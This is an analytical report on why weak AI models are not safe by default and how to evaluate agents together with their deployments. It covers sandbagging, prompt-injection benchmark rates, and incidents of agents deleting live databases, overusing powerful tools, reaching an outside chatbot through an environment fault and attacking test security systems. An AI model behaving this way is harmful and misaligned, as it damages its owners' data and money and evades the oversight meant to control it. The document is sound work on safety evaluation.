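Some harms clearly do require a capable model. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can replace scarce human expertise, which Anthropic identifies as the main barrier to making them. If that is right, a model without this expertise would not remove the barrier.

The premise is much weaker when a threshold describes a method of causing harm. Suppose a hospital worries that an agent might erase its patient records. An outsider might need an unknown software flaw to reach them, but the agent that maintains the database needs only the command for deleting records. A low score on a test of finding unknown flaws suggests that the agent would struggle to break into other hospitals, but it is almost no evidence that the records it maintains are safe. The bank insiders and the employee who reduced people's bills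 also did their damage without the skills a hacking test would measure.

A model below a capability threshold can still do damage, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic (2026) explained on 10 February that its rules at the time required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Ten weeks later, the model deleted PocketOS's database. Opus 4.6 was one of the most skilled models on sale, but it was weak by the measure Anthropic used to decide whether the written case was required.

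The determination that the model had not crossed the threshold may still have been correct, because the threshold was about automating AI research, and deleting a car rental firm's bookings is no evidence of that ability. Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, though the threshold did not require one. But being below the AI research threshold does not show that a model can be trusted with a company's database.

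### Whether tests would reveal the skill

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the evaluators used the wrong instructions, tools or number of attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes, as Sharkey and colleagues do, that tests can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

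Their best evidence is a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws. A project called Naptime then put the same model, without retraining, in a better harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A safety case based on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 14 or more.

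A model can also learn from the text it reads while it works. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might reach the necessary level this way. This matters for agents in companies, because a company's folders are full of instructions for its own systems. If an evaluator tests a model without those instructions, the model has less information during the test than it will have at the company.

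Even in a perfectly designed test, an agent can fail every attempt and still be likely to succeed at least once when it has many more chances. An agent with success rate p fails 32 times in a row with probability (1 − p)³², which falls below 5% only if p is greater than about 9%. The small model's 32 straight failures on the login task described earlier are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 9%. An agent with that rate and 20 similar systems within reach would have about an 85% chance of succeeding on at least one.

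To conclude with the usual 95% confidence that an agent has less than a 5% chance of succeeding on at least one of 400 systems, evaluators would need to see it fail more than 23,000 times in a row. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the real systems are like the test systems. If one of the 400 has a password in a text file and none of the test systems did, no number of test failures can show that the agent would fail on that system.

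Developers usually respond by trying harder to bring out what a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation among the aims that developers' policies share. But the aim is hard to meet. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its recent tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

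Goemans and colleagues write that the upper limit of what a model can do is increasingly hard to establish, and that developers are turning to the narrower question of what someone with certain resources could get the model to do in a certain time. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, who accept that tests could in principle settle the risk of misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators could meet that condition without finding everything a model could ever do.

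The answer works less well for misalignment, because no attacker with a known budget is trying to get something out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might use abilities that its evaluators had failed to find. But for a weak agent, evaluators can adapt the narrower question and ask what the model could do with its current harness, memory and hours, since it will have no others unless somebody supplies them or it finds them.

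A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks a skill. If skilled evaluators spend weeks with a model, try several harnesses and give it every hint they can think of, and it still can't write a working command, it is probably bad at writing commands. Each failure under different conditions makes it less likely that the model has the skill. Barnett and Thiergart are right that these failures never add up to proof, but operators of bridges and aircraft also act without proof. How much evidence is enough depends on the possible harm.

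### Whether the tests really came back negative

The premise that the tests do not reveal the skill depends on how somebody interprets the results. When Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already committed to writing sabotage reports for all later frontier models that were clearly more capable, so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

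By August, the models' skill was only part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to act unnoticed. Others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they occurred. The report considers internal and external use separately. The first limitation it lists is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

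OpenAI ran the model that broke into Hugging Face without monitoring because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. Anyone could make the same mistake with a weaker model by underestimating its skill and leaving out a safeguard that turns out to be needed.

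A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for an argument that is supposed to work whatever the model's aims are. If a misaligned model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, its aims have affected the evidence that it is incapable, so the argument depends on those aims after all.

One proposed remedy is to train the model briefly on correct answers, so that it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for abilities that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known flaws, but not for abilities that no human has. That limitation is much less of a problem for weak models, because people can easily demonstrate the skills that matter there, such as using a terminal or finding a password. So, for this premise at least, the inability argument is probably most reliable for weak models and well-understood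 tasks.

### What can substitute for skill

Even if the tests are excellent and the model lacks the skill, its surroundings may make up for that and let it cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from training the base model, and describe three main types.

An **inference gain** comes from giving a model more computing power while it works. Qwen3-4B, a model with only four billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many of its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally better, on several well-known benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. An operator can supply this gain by paying for longer runs. But small models are poor at telling which of their attempts have worked, so extra attempts help most when the task itself gives a clear signal of success.

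A **systems gain** comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, better instructions or a team of cooperating agents. Naptime's success with GPT-4 Turbo is an example. Google's successor to Naptime, Big Sleep, gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown flaw. Such systems take expertise to design, but Goemans and colleagues point out that a good design spreads freely once somebody has found it, whereas a proprietary model does not. A person who installs a popular harness may therefore give a weak agent the benefit of work that neither the person nor the agent could have done.

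An **asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers did not have. Goemans and colleagues mostly give examples of government secrets and special equipment, such as undisclosed software flaws, data on dangerous pathogens or a classified training ground for cyberattacks. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They say the size of this effect is very hard to estimate, and that it concerns only the few organisations that hold such assets.

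A payroll password also fits their definition, though they don't discuss one, because the firm has it and the developer did not when testing the model. Every company has passwords, so the reassurance about a few organisations no longer holds. Specialised data, such as data on software flaws, can make a model better at breaking in, whereas a password makes breaking in unnecessary. The premise has to exclude both effects. A test of how much an asset improves a model would miss the second if it counted only successful break-ins.

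Another AI model can also be a substitute. OpenAI reported an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent was working on a training task that involved searching. According to 日本時事新聞, a fault in how the training environment looked up internet addresses let the agent send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. The agent ran on a highly capable research model. A weaker agent with an open connection would have even more reason to ask for help, and would only need to be able to write a question.

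Many copies of a model working together can also make up for the skill each one lacks. OpenAI says it has strict controls during research partly because it sometimes runs models on a much larger scale there than in public use, and it mentions the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Evaluators who test one copy of a model learn little about what 10,000 could do by dividing up a task and sharing their results.

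Goemans and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this argument. The base model still limits what a harness or extra computing power can achieve, and many of the most impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. A weak model in Big Sleep's harness might find nothing. They reply that as widely available models improve, a wider range of people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best results still require the best models. This is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that on difficult tasks, weaker models can still lag behind the best ones after people have added everything they can.

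The objection is much weaker when applied to passwords and permissions. A better harness multiplies what a model can already do, so it does little for a model that can do almost nothing. But a password lets a model skip a step in the task, which helps a model that could never have managed that step more than one that would have managed it anyway.

### What changes after the tests

The argument's last premise is that nothing relevant changes later. This may be true at release and false a month later, even if the model's parameters stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo got a poor result at first and a much better one after its harness changed, with no change to the model. Companies also add tools to agents and give them new responsibilities, and each addition can supply the substitute that was missing.

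Goemans and colleagues expect three further kinds of change to become important, including embodiment and diffusion. Embodiment means connecting a model to sensors and motors, which could turn a false statement that would only annoy a chatbot user into a physical hazard. Diffusion means the combined effects of many agents at work in the same economy. Some of these effects, such as one failure setting off others, don't appear when evaluators test a model by itself.

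The third is continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after release. That usually means changing its parameters, so the model in use gradually diverges from the one evaluators tested. Current models mostly stay fixed after release, because learning new tasks tends to damage their performance on old ones. But agents can already save notes and read them in later sessions. An agent that has worked at a firm for six months may have a file that no evaluator has seen, explaining where everything is.

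The developer may also replace the model behind an agent with a newer version. The old test results then no longer describe the agent, but its permissions usually stay the same. Developers once hoped to keep a safety buffer by detecting weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the ability itself appeared. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs might come too late or not at all. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it could not confidently predict the size of such a buffer with its techniques.

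The premise is still useful despite these changes, but it needs an expiry date or a list of events that cancel it, such as a new model, a new tool or wider permissions. OpenAI's safety reviews between stages follow this logic for its own models. A developer can't do the same for an open-weight model after release, because it can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

### The case for relying on capability

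Developers wrote these thresholds to address the most severe harms. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other harms under separate rules. Developers didn't design the thresholds to prevent losses like that of PocketOS's database. That loss is a counterexample to the claim that a model below the threshold is safe, but developers don't make that claim in their frameworks.

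The premise about skill is also most plausible for catastrophic harms, because an agent with access but little skill can rarely keep going once people try to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls capability an indirect proxy for risk. Such a proxy can still be useful, just as a driver's age helps an insurer set a price without determining who will crash.

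Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, goes further and argues, with rough estimates, that the risk from misalignment rises steeply with capability. There are good reasons to expect this. A more capable agent is harder to stop, and people are likely to trust it with more important work. Greater capability would then give the agent more access as well as helping it make better use of that access.

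Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe per deployment rises tenfold with each generation of models. A model two generations behind would need a hundred times as many deployments as the newest one to contribute the same risk. Small models are cheap and numerous, but probably not numerous enough to contribute as much risk if the chance really rises that steeply and their deployments are no more sensitive. In that case, a developer with a limited monitoring budget should spend most of it on its strongest models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, so a company needs some way to decide which models to monitor.

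But the estimates are rough, and we can infer little about ordinary losses from a steep rise in catastrophic risk. The risk of a deleted database might rise slowly with capability, or even fall if better models check more carefully. Models also don't necessarily become more willing to do harm as they become more skilled. OpenAI built a test with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, in a simulation where it was instructed to develop exploits. Astra, which is better at hacking, never attempted one.

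The result doesn't show that skill makes models safer, because most of that improvement presumably came from OpenAI's work on alignment, and a more skilled model might be better at recognising a test. But it does mean that a weaker model can be more dangerous in a given setting if its developers put less effort into its behaviour and its operator gives it the same access. People who choose an old or cheap model because they think its weakness makes it safer may be choosing the more dangerous one.

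Anthropic's current policy gives the inability argument a limited role. Anthropic recommends that the industry require a strong argument against sabotage once its misalignment threshold applies. When the risk is only just plausible, that argument may be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the model's tendencies. An argument from weakness is thus acceptable as a starting point, for sabotage only, as long as someone keeps checking that it still holds.

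### A version of the argument that holds

"This model is safe because it is weak" fails as an argument because it leaves out the harm and the deployment. The harm determines which skill matters, and the deployment determines what could substitute for that skill if the model lacks it. When someone specifies both, the argument can be quite good.

The difference is clear when we consider whether the invoice agent from earlier sections can redirect somebody's salary. At first, the firm leaves the payroll password in a folder, and the Friday program copies any change in the staff spreadsheet into payroll. Later, the firm deletes the notes, changes the password and stops the Friday program from altering bank details.

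| Premise | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needs a skill | False, apart from reading a file or editing a spreadsheet | True, since the agent would have to break into payroll or deceive someone |
| Tests would reveal the skill | True of these simple skills | Plausible, if evaluators use a copy of the firm's systems and allow many attempts |
| Tests do not reveal it | False, because the agent reads and edits files every day | Depends on the results, including those for deception |
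| The firm supplies no substitute | False | True only if no other password, program, colleague or AI model will do the work |
| Nothing relevant changes | The argument has already failed | True until the firm changes the model, its tools or its permissions |

The model is equally weak in both columns, but its low score on hacking tests is evidence of safety only after the repairs, because only then would the agent have to hack to cause the harm. Reducing access therefore strengthens the inability argument by making the harm require skill again.

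The argument may hold for a different harm, such as designing a new biological weapon. That takes expertise the weak agent lacks, and a folder of invoices doesn't supply it, so the firm wouldn't have to search its own files for a substitute. It would still have to make sure that the agent couldn't get the expertise elsewhere, for example from a stronger model with poor safeguards.

No single party has all the evidence. The developer can test the model's skill but has never seen the firm's folders. Only the firm can look through those, and it usually can't test a model properly and may not hear when a new harness makes the model better at breaking in. If the developer calls the model safe based on its tests, and the firm treats that as permission to connect it to payroll, nobody has checked whether something in the deployment makes up for the skill the model lacks.

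## Evaluating a model together with its surroundings

Finding out whether a deployment makes up for a model's lack of skill requires testing the two together, but developers mostly test the model by itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common methods. Developers compare a new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe, test for a particular skill that experts see as the main obstacle to a disaster, or simulate much of an attack with and without the model's help. The Forum expects comparing scores to be enough in most cases for models behind the frontier. That is reasonable for the disasters it considers, such as those involving biological weapons. But it means a weak model can reach customers after relatively little testing, and comparing scores provides no information about the customers' systems.

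*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment, so a test result applies only to that combination. A deployment test measures how often the agent does something its operator doesn't want and how much damage that does, whereas a capability test counts the tasks a model can complete.

### Changing one thing at a time

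To learn how much an agent's tools and permissions matter, an evaluator can run the same model in different deployments and compare the share of runs in which it causes harm. Running different models in the same deployment shows how much the model matters.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) kept the model fixed. He built an agent on GPT-5.1, gave it five tools, including a terminal, and ran it ten times in each of four situations. He then added a restriction suited to each situation and repeated the runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading secrets or using a powerful tool it didn't need.

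| Situation | Restriction | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs only files, but the agent also has a terminal | A list of permitted tools | 40% | 0% |
| A file contains malicious instructions | A filter on what the agent reads | 90% | 50% |
| Keys and passwords are stored where the agent runs | Removing them | 100% | 0% |
| The agent can run scripts that leak secrets | A check before each script runs | 100% | 0% |

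The agent was equally skilled before and after the restrictions. Some of the improvement is almost guaranteed, since an agent can't misuse a terminal it no longer has, but this is also why such restrictions are attractive. They interfered little with the agent's work here. It completed 60% of its tasks instead of 70% in the first situation, and all of them in the others. But ten runs is a small sample. Where harm was still possible, ten safe runs in a row are compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 26%.

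Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, giving eleven models the same tools. Each of their 544 simulated tasks came with six tools, three of which had more access than the task needed. Any of the six could do the job, so a model had no good reason to choose a more powerful one. The narrower tools sometimes failed with a temporary fault, such as a lost connection.

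The small models Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 64.9% and 55.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Temporary faults made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but switched to one in 35 after trying two narrower tools. If a company gives a small model both a broad key and a narrow one, the model may be more likely than a stronger model to use the broad one.

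Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *HarnessRisk* that the effects of the model and the deployment don't simply add up, so evaluators can't rely on testing each separately. They ran four models in three harnesses on 128 office tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent followed the hidden instruction.

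| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

DeepSeek and GLM look equally risky in OpenClaw, but moving them to Hermes lowers GLM's rate by 30.9 points and raises DeepSeek's by 11.4. If the effects of the model and its surroundings were additive, the move would change both rates by the same amount. Instead, the changes differ by 42.3 points, which an evaluator who had tested both models only in OpenClaw could not have predicted.

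The table also suggests that the model matters, not just its surroundings. The models' averages across harnesses range from 24% to 67%, while the harnesses' averages across models range only from 33% to 55%. However, all three harnesses gave the agents considerable access, so the experiment compares ways of managing access rather than access with no access.

An operator can't reliably predict these differences from a model's skill alone. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, found two models that each completed 97.2% of the harmless versions of its tasks but differed by 39.3 percentage points in how often attacks on them succeeded. Harm was common for weaker models in every harness, so changing the harness helped them less than it helped stronger ones. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), however, more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate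 because they were better at following complex instructions.

### Rebuilding real incidents

The most careful version of this design changes only the suspected cause of an incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to rebuild 96 reported incidents offline. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work shared the database with the live site. Wang and colleagues built two copies of the project, one whose software tests used the live database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of their sessions with the first copy and in none of 15 sessions with the second.

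For each model, they estimate

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

Only the hazard changes, so any difference beyond chance comes from it. Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Removing the hazard therefore lowered each model's rate by more than the 15-point gap between the best and worst models.

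These incidents had already gone wrong once, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Most look more like mistakes than misalignment. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. When a warning named the hazard and its consequence, every model caused less harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell to 2%. Most of the harm remained when an equally long note didn't mention the hazard. A misaligned agent could ignore the warning, but it still couldn't wipe a live database if it had no connection to it.

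An agent can also do little harm because it often fails at tasks of any kind. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the five proprietary models rarely carried out the harmful tasks, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless ones. Evaluators therefore need to measure useful work as well as harm. Otherwise an agent may pass because it got stuck, and become dangerous when an update fixes the problem.

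### Two attempts to measure more than skill

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object to treating a high score on a hacking test as a measure of danger. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and estimating its consequences. A test of skill covers only part of frequency, which also depends on whether criminals would bother to use the model. They are more likely to use it if it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

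As a case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during a break-in, phrased so that their purpose wasn't obvious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 90% to 99% of them and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. The answers would save an attacker some time without making attacks much cheaper or larger, and a complete novice still couldn't carry one out.

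All three models are more than two years old, and today's would presumably do better. The rating is also a judgement, so another assessor could disagree with it. Even as models improve, though, skill matters only where a lack of it was the obstacle. Chatbots can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, perhaps because writing the emails was never the hard part. Similarly, if a weak agent already has the password, its low hacking score is a poor guide to the harm it could do, just as chatbots' skill at writing phishing emails was.

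Their framework assumes that a person chooses to misuse the model, so it needs one change for misaligned agents. In place of that assumption, an assessor would use the two rates described earlier: how often the agent meets a tempting situation, and how often it then oversteps.

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, start from the victim. Many safety tests ask whether an agent would help a criminal hurt someone else, but the company that deploys the agent can be the one that suffers. They define the owner as whoever deploys the agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. Let U be the value the owner places on a state of affairs, s₀ the state before the agent acts and s′ the state afterwards. The agent has caused owner-harm if U(s′) < U(s₀) and at least one of its actions contributed to the change. They list eight kinds:

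- leaking credentials;
- exposing the company's infrastructure;
- exposing private data;
- revealing confidential business relationships;
- destroying data or other assets;
- smuggling data out through permitted tools;
- falling under an attacker's control;
- acting without required approval.

The definition rightly makes harm depend on the owner, since sending a file to a certain address may be routine at one firm and a serious leak at another. But it compares the outcome with the starting point rather than with what a careful employee would have done. If a flood is ruining a warehouse and the agent saves half the stock, the owner is still worse off than before. The definition also leaves out harm to anyone other than the owner, such as the people whose car rental bookings disappeared with PocketOS's database.

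Zhang and Jiang tested Nous, their own safety filter, which examines an agent's actions and blocks suspicious ones. They didn't measure how often agents harm their owners. On AgentHarm, an existing test of whether agents help with crime, Nous caught all 176 harmful cases with no false alarms. On AgentDojo, where planted instructions turn an agent against its owner, it caught only four of 27 cases, or 14.8%.

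The drop came mostly from the filter's fixed rules, which were written to detect dangerous terminal commands and file operations, while the agents in AgentDojo sent money and emails. A language model with no special preparation caught about 63% of the cases in the first test and 59% in the second. A company that relied on the perfect score would have bought a filter that missed most attacks in an office like AgentDojo's.

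Zhang and Jiang's own benchmark has 300 harmful and 150 harmless cases. Nous caught 75.3% of the harmful cases, or 85.3% with an extra check of files and sequences of actions, and raised false alarms on 3.3% of the harmless ones. Zhang and Jiang warn against treating these results as independent, because one author built the benchmark after tuning Nous and labelled every case alone.

In a small pilot, the ordinary language model received only the name of a tool and its settings, with no description of the task. It caught 30% of the 15 crime cases and 8% of the 12 AgentDojo cases. The exact figures mean little with so few cases, but any checker would struggle to recognise a wrong payment without knowing what payment the owner wanted. Zhang and Jiang recommend that tests include a list of what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts and what the owner has authorised.

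### A support agent that can pay refunds

Stix and colleagues recommend steps for reviewing a deployment before it starts. They had far larger disasters in mind, but their example is an assistant that manages one person's email, and the steps work just as well for a shop. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers, look up orders and pay refunds. On a normal day, the shop handles 2,000 conversations and pays about $4,000 in refunds.

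**Context.** The shop first describes the agent's environment and use, and decides whether the stakes are high. In this case they aren't, although the agent handles money and home addresses. The shop then looks for failures that could spread. For instance, if a refund marks an item as back in stock in the warehouse program, a false refund could lead the shop to sell goods it doesn't have.

Stix and colleagues also ask operators to assume that a misalignment or malfunction will occur and work out what could go wrong. Suppose the agent's real aim is to end each conversation with a high rating from the customer. The easiest way to do that is to refund everyone, which requires no skill beyond what the job already demands.

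**Affordances and permissions.** For each affordance, the shop asks whether the job requires it, what else the agent could do with it, and how permissions could limit that. It then cuts each permission to the minimum and considers whether the time saved is worth the loss of human oversight. In the email example, Stix and colleagues remove internet access because the assistant can reply without it. They let the assistant archive messages but not delete them.

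| What the shop planned to allow | Does the job need it? | What a misaligned agent could do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders | Yes | Reveal one customer's address to another | Only the orders of the customer in the conversation |
| Paying refunds | Yes | Refund goods that nobody returned | Only to the original card, and never more than the customer paid; a person approves anything over $100; a daily limit of $6,000 |
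| Sending messages | Yes | Promise money the shop doesn't owe | Only in the open conversation, with fixed wording for refund terms |
| Changing customers' accounts | No | Lock customers out or redirect their orders | Remove |
| Deleting conversations | No | Destroy the evidence of wrong refunds | Remove |
| Using the internet | No | Send out customer data or find other tools | Remove |

The agent's messages need limits because a promise can cost as much as a payment. Zhang and Jiang cite a chatbot that committed Air Canada to refund terms the airline had not authorised. The payment system has to enforce the limits on refunds, since PocketOS and Yue both found that written instructions were not enough.

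The last recommendation is to consider whether the agent could talk people into giving it more access. Stix and colleagues worry mainly about advanced future systems, but a weak agent can also send a busy supervisor 200 approval requests a day until the supervisor asks for a higher limit. The shop could let only its finance manager raise the limit, and only after seeing a sample of the refunds.

The shop now tests the agent on a copy of its systems with invented customers and no connection to a bank. Some customers deserve refunds, some don't, and some are very persistent. The shop tries its current model and a cheaper one, each with the planned permissions and again with the reduced ones. It records how many wrong refunds the agent pays, how much they cost and how many deserved refunds it completes.

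Suppose the cheaper model, with the reduced permissions, pays no wrong refunds in 300 conversations. If the test customers resemble real ones, its true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 20 wrong refunds a day, or $2,000 at $100 each. This estimate applies only to a normal day. If one customer finds a phrase that always works and posts it online, the rate could rise far above 1% by the afternoon. Even then, the daily limit keeps refunds from costing the shop more than $6,000 before somebody looks at them, provided that the agent can't change the limit and no other program will pay on its behalf.

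### Objections to testing deployments

The most obvious objection is that there are far too many deployments to evaluate. A popular model may run in thousands of companies, each with different tools, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators can't assume a score from one deployment holds in another.

Many deployments are variations on a few common types, so a developer could test a standard refund agent with the broadest permissions it is willing to support. If the agent can't cause a serious loss with those permissions, removing some of them can't make the worst case worse. It could still make harm more frequent, because an agent may look for another route when one is blocked. A customer with narrower permissions would therefore want at least a short test of its own. Testing is also getting cheaper. Wang and colleagues spent an average of $3.28 to build each replication, and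 they put the cost of rerunning the set on a new model at between $0.54 and $47. Expensive tests by experts can then be reserved for places where a failure would be hard to undo, such as hospitals and payment networks.

Developers also can't see inside their customers' systems, and customers have good reasons not to show them. But a developer can send the test to the customer. Wang and colleagues' replications run offline, and a program checks the files and records at the end for harm. A shop could run similar tests on a copy of its own system and report only the results. It would have to add its own hazards, because the developer wouldn't know about details such as a payroll password in a former employee's notes. With an open-weight model, whoever deploys it has to do all of this work.

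An agent's permissions can change after it is tested. The shop might pass its review in March, and in April somebody might give the agent access to gift cards for a promotion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that approval of an agent can't be a one-time decision. The shop can automate part of the reassessment by saving a list of the tested model, tools, keys and limits, and setting the harness not to start if anything differs. This check would catch the gift card access but not a change elsewhere, such as a new program that acts on the agent's notes, so somebody still has to review the surroundings from time to time.

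The hardest objection is that a realistic test can itself do harm, as the hacking tests of 2026 showed. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that unexpected abilities may appear during an evaluation, and that evaluators may deliberately relax safeguards to see what a model does without them. But if evaluators remove everything real, the results may not apply outside the test. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce sensitive settings such as military networks and should not try to, and that evaluators should disclose what their tests leave out.

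For most business deployments, the conflict is less severe than it sounds, because the agent's tools must behave realistically but can do so without real consequences. Bai and colleagues gave their agents simulated payment and messaging services, switched off the outside network and reset everything before each run. The shop can use a copy of its refund system that runs the same software but sends no money.

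An operator can also learn a lot without running any AI. Before Wang and colleagues used a replication, they ran a script that took the reckless action, to confirm that the harm was possible. The shop can use a script to request a $10,000 refund to a new card. If the payment system rejects the request, it will also reject the same request from the agent, whatever the agent's aims.

Scripts and simulations will miss problems that nobody thought of. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) put agents into a live laboratory environment for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to find their weaknesses. This can reveal surprising failures, but it doesn't measure how often failures normally occur, because the participants were trying to cause them. If a test needs real connections, Lu suggests using diverse supervisors, an independent verifier, silent monitoring, and a coordinated way to shut everything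 down. The shop could also start with real customers and a daily limit of $200, so that the first weeks are a test with a known maximum loss.

### Who should test, and when to test again

The developer, the deployer and an outside evaluator can each cover what they know best.

| Who | What they can test well | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's skill and tendencies, with and without its usual safeguards, in several common harnesses | Passwords, connected programs and habits at a particular company |
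| Deployer | What its permissions really allow, whether its limits and backups work, and how the agent does on its own tasks | Skills that take expertise to bring out, and faults that appear only across many customers |
| Outside evaluator | Comparisons between models and deployments, and whether the other two have tested honestly | Anything the developer or deployer doesn't let it see |

Developers could share more with deployers than a capability score, for example the harnesses they used and the situations in which the model overstepped. CSIS wants government agencies that buy frontier systems to require recurring evaluations, incident reports and records of what the systems do. It also wants Congress to fund access for independent evaluators. A large company could put similar terms in its contracts, but a small business probably can't.

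Somebody also has to decide whether the test results justify releasing the agent. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates this decision from the report by people who tried to make the agent misbehave, because the report doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision about the shop's agent belongs to the shop, which would bear most of any loss.

Stix and colleagues recommend repeating their checklist at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one or when an inbox starts to receive more confidential mail. For the refund agent, the following changes should lead to a new test:

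- a different model or a new version of the same one, including a weaker one;
- a new harness, or a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next;
- a new tool, key or data source, or a higher limit;
- another program or agent that starts to act on what this agent writes;
- use for more valuable goods or more sensitive customers;
- an incident, either at the shop or at another company with a similar set-up.

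A weaker model belongs on the list because Yang and colleagues found that small models can be more likely to use powerful tools they don't need. How much the shop needs to retest can depend on the change. If it removes a tool, it may need to check only that the agent still does its job. If it changes the model, it needs to rerun the whole set of conversations.

### How to word the verdict

"This model is safe" is too broad a conclusion to draw from any of these tests. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) offers its own benchmark for agents that operate phones as a way to diagnose faults and not as a certificate that an agent is safe to deploy. A useful verdict names the use, the permissions and the conditions that would end it. The shop's might read:

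> This agent, running the tested version of the model, may answer customers and pay refunds of up to $100 to the original card, with a daily limit of $6,000. It paid no wrong refunds in 300 test conversations. We accept a possible loss of $6,000 in a day. This approval ends on 1 June, or earlier if the model, harness, tools, limits or connected programs change.

Anyone who later wants to connect the agent to the shop's bank account can see that the approval doesn't cover it. The wording also separates what the shop measured from what it decided to accept, so a manager who thinks $6,000 is too much can lower the limit without disputing the test.

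### What the law requires

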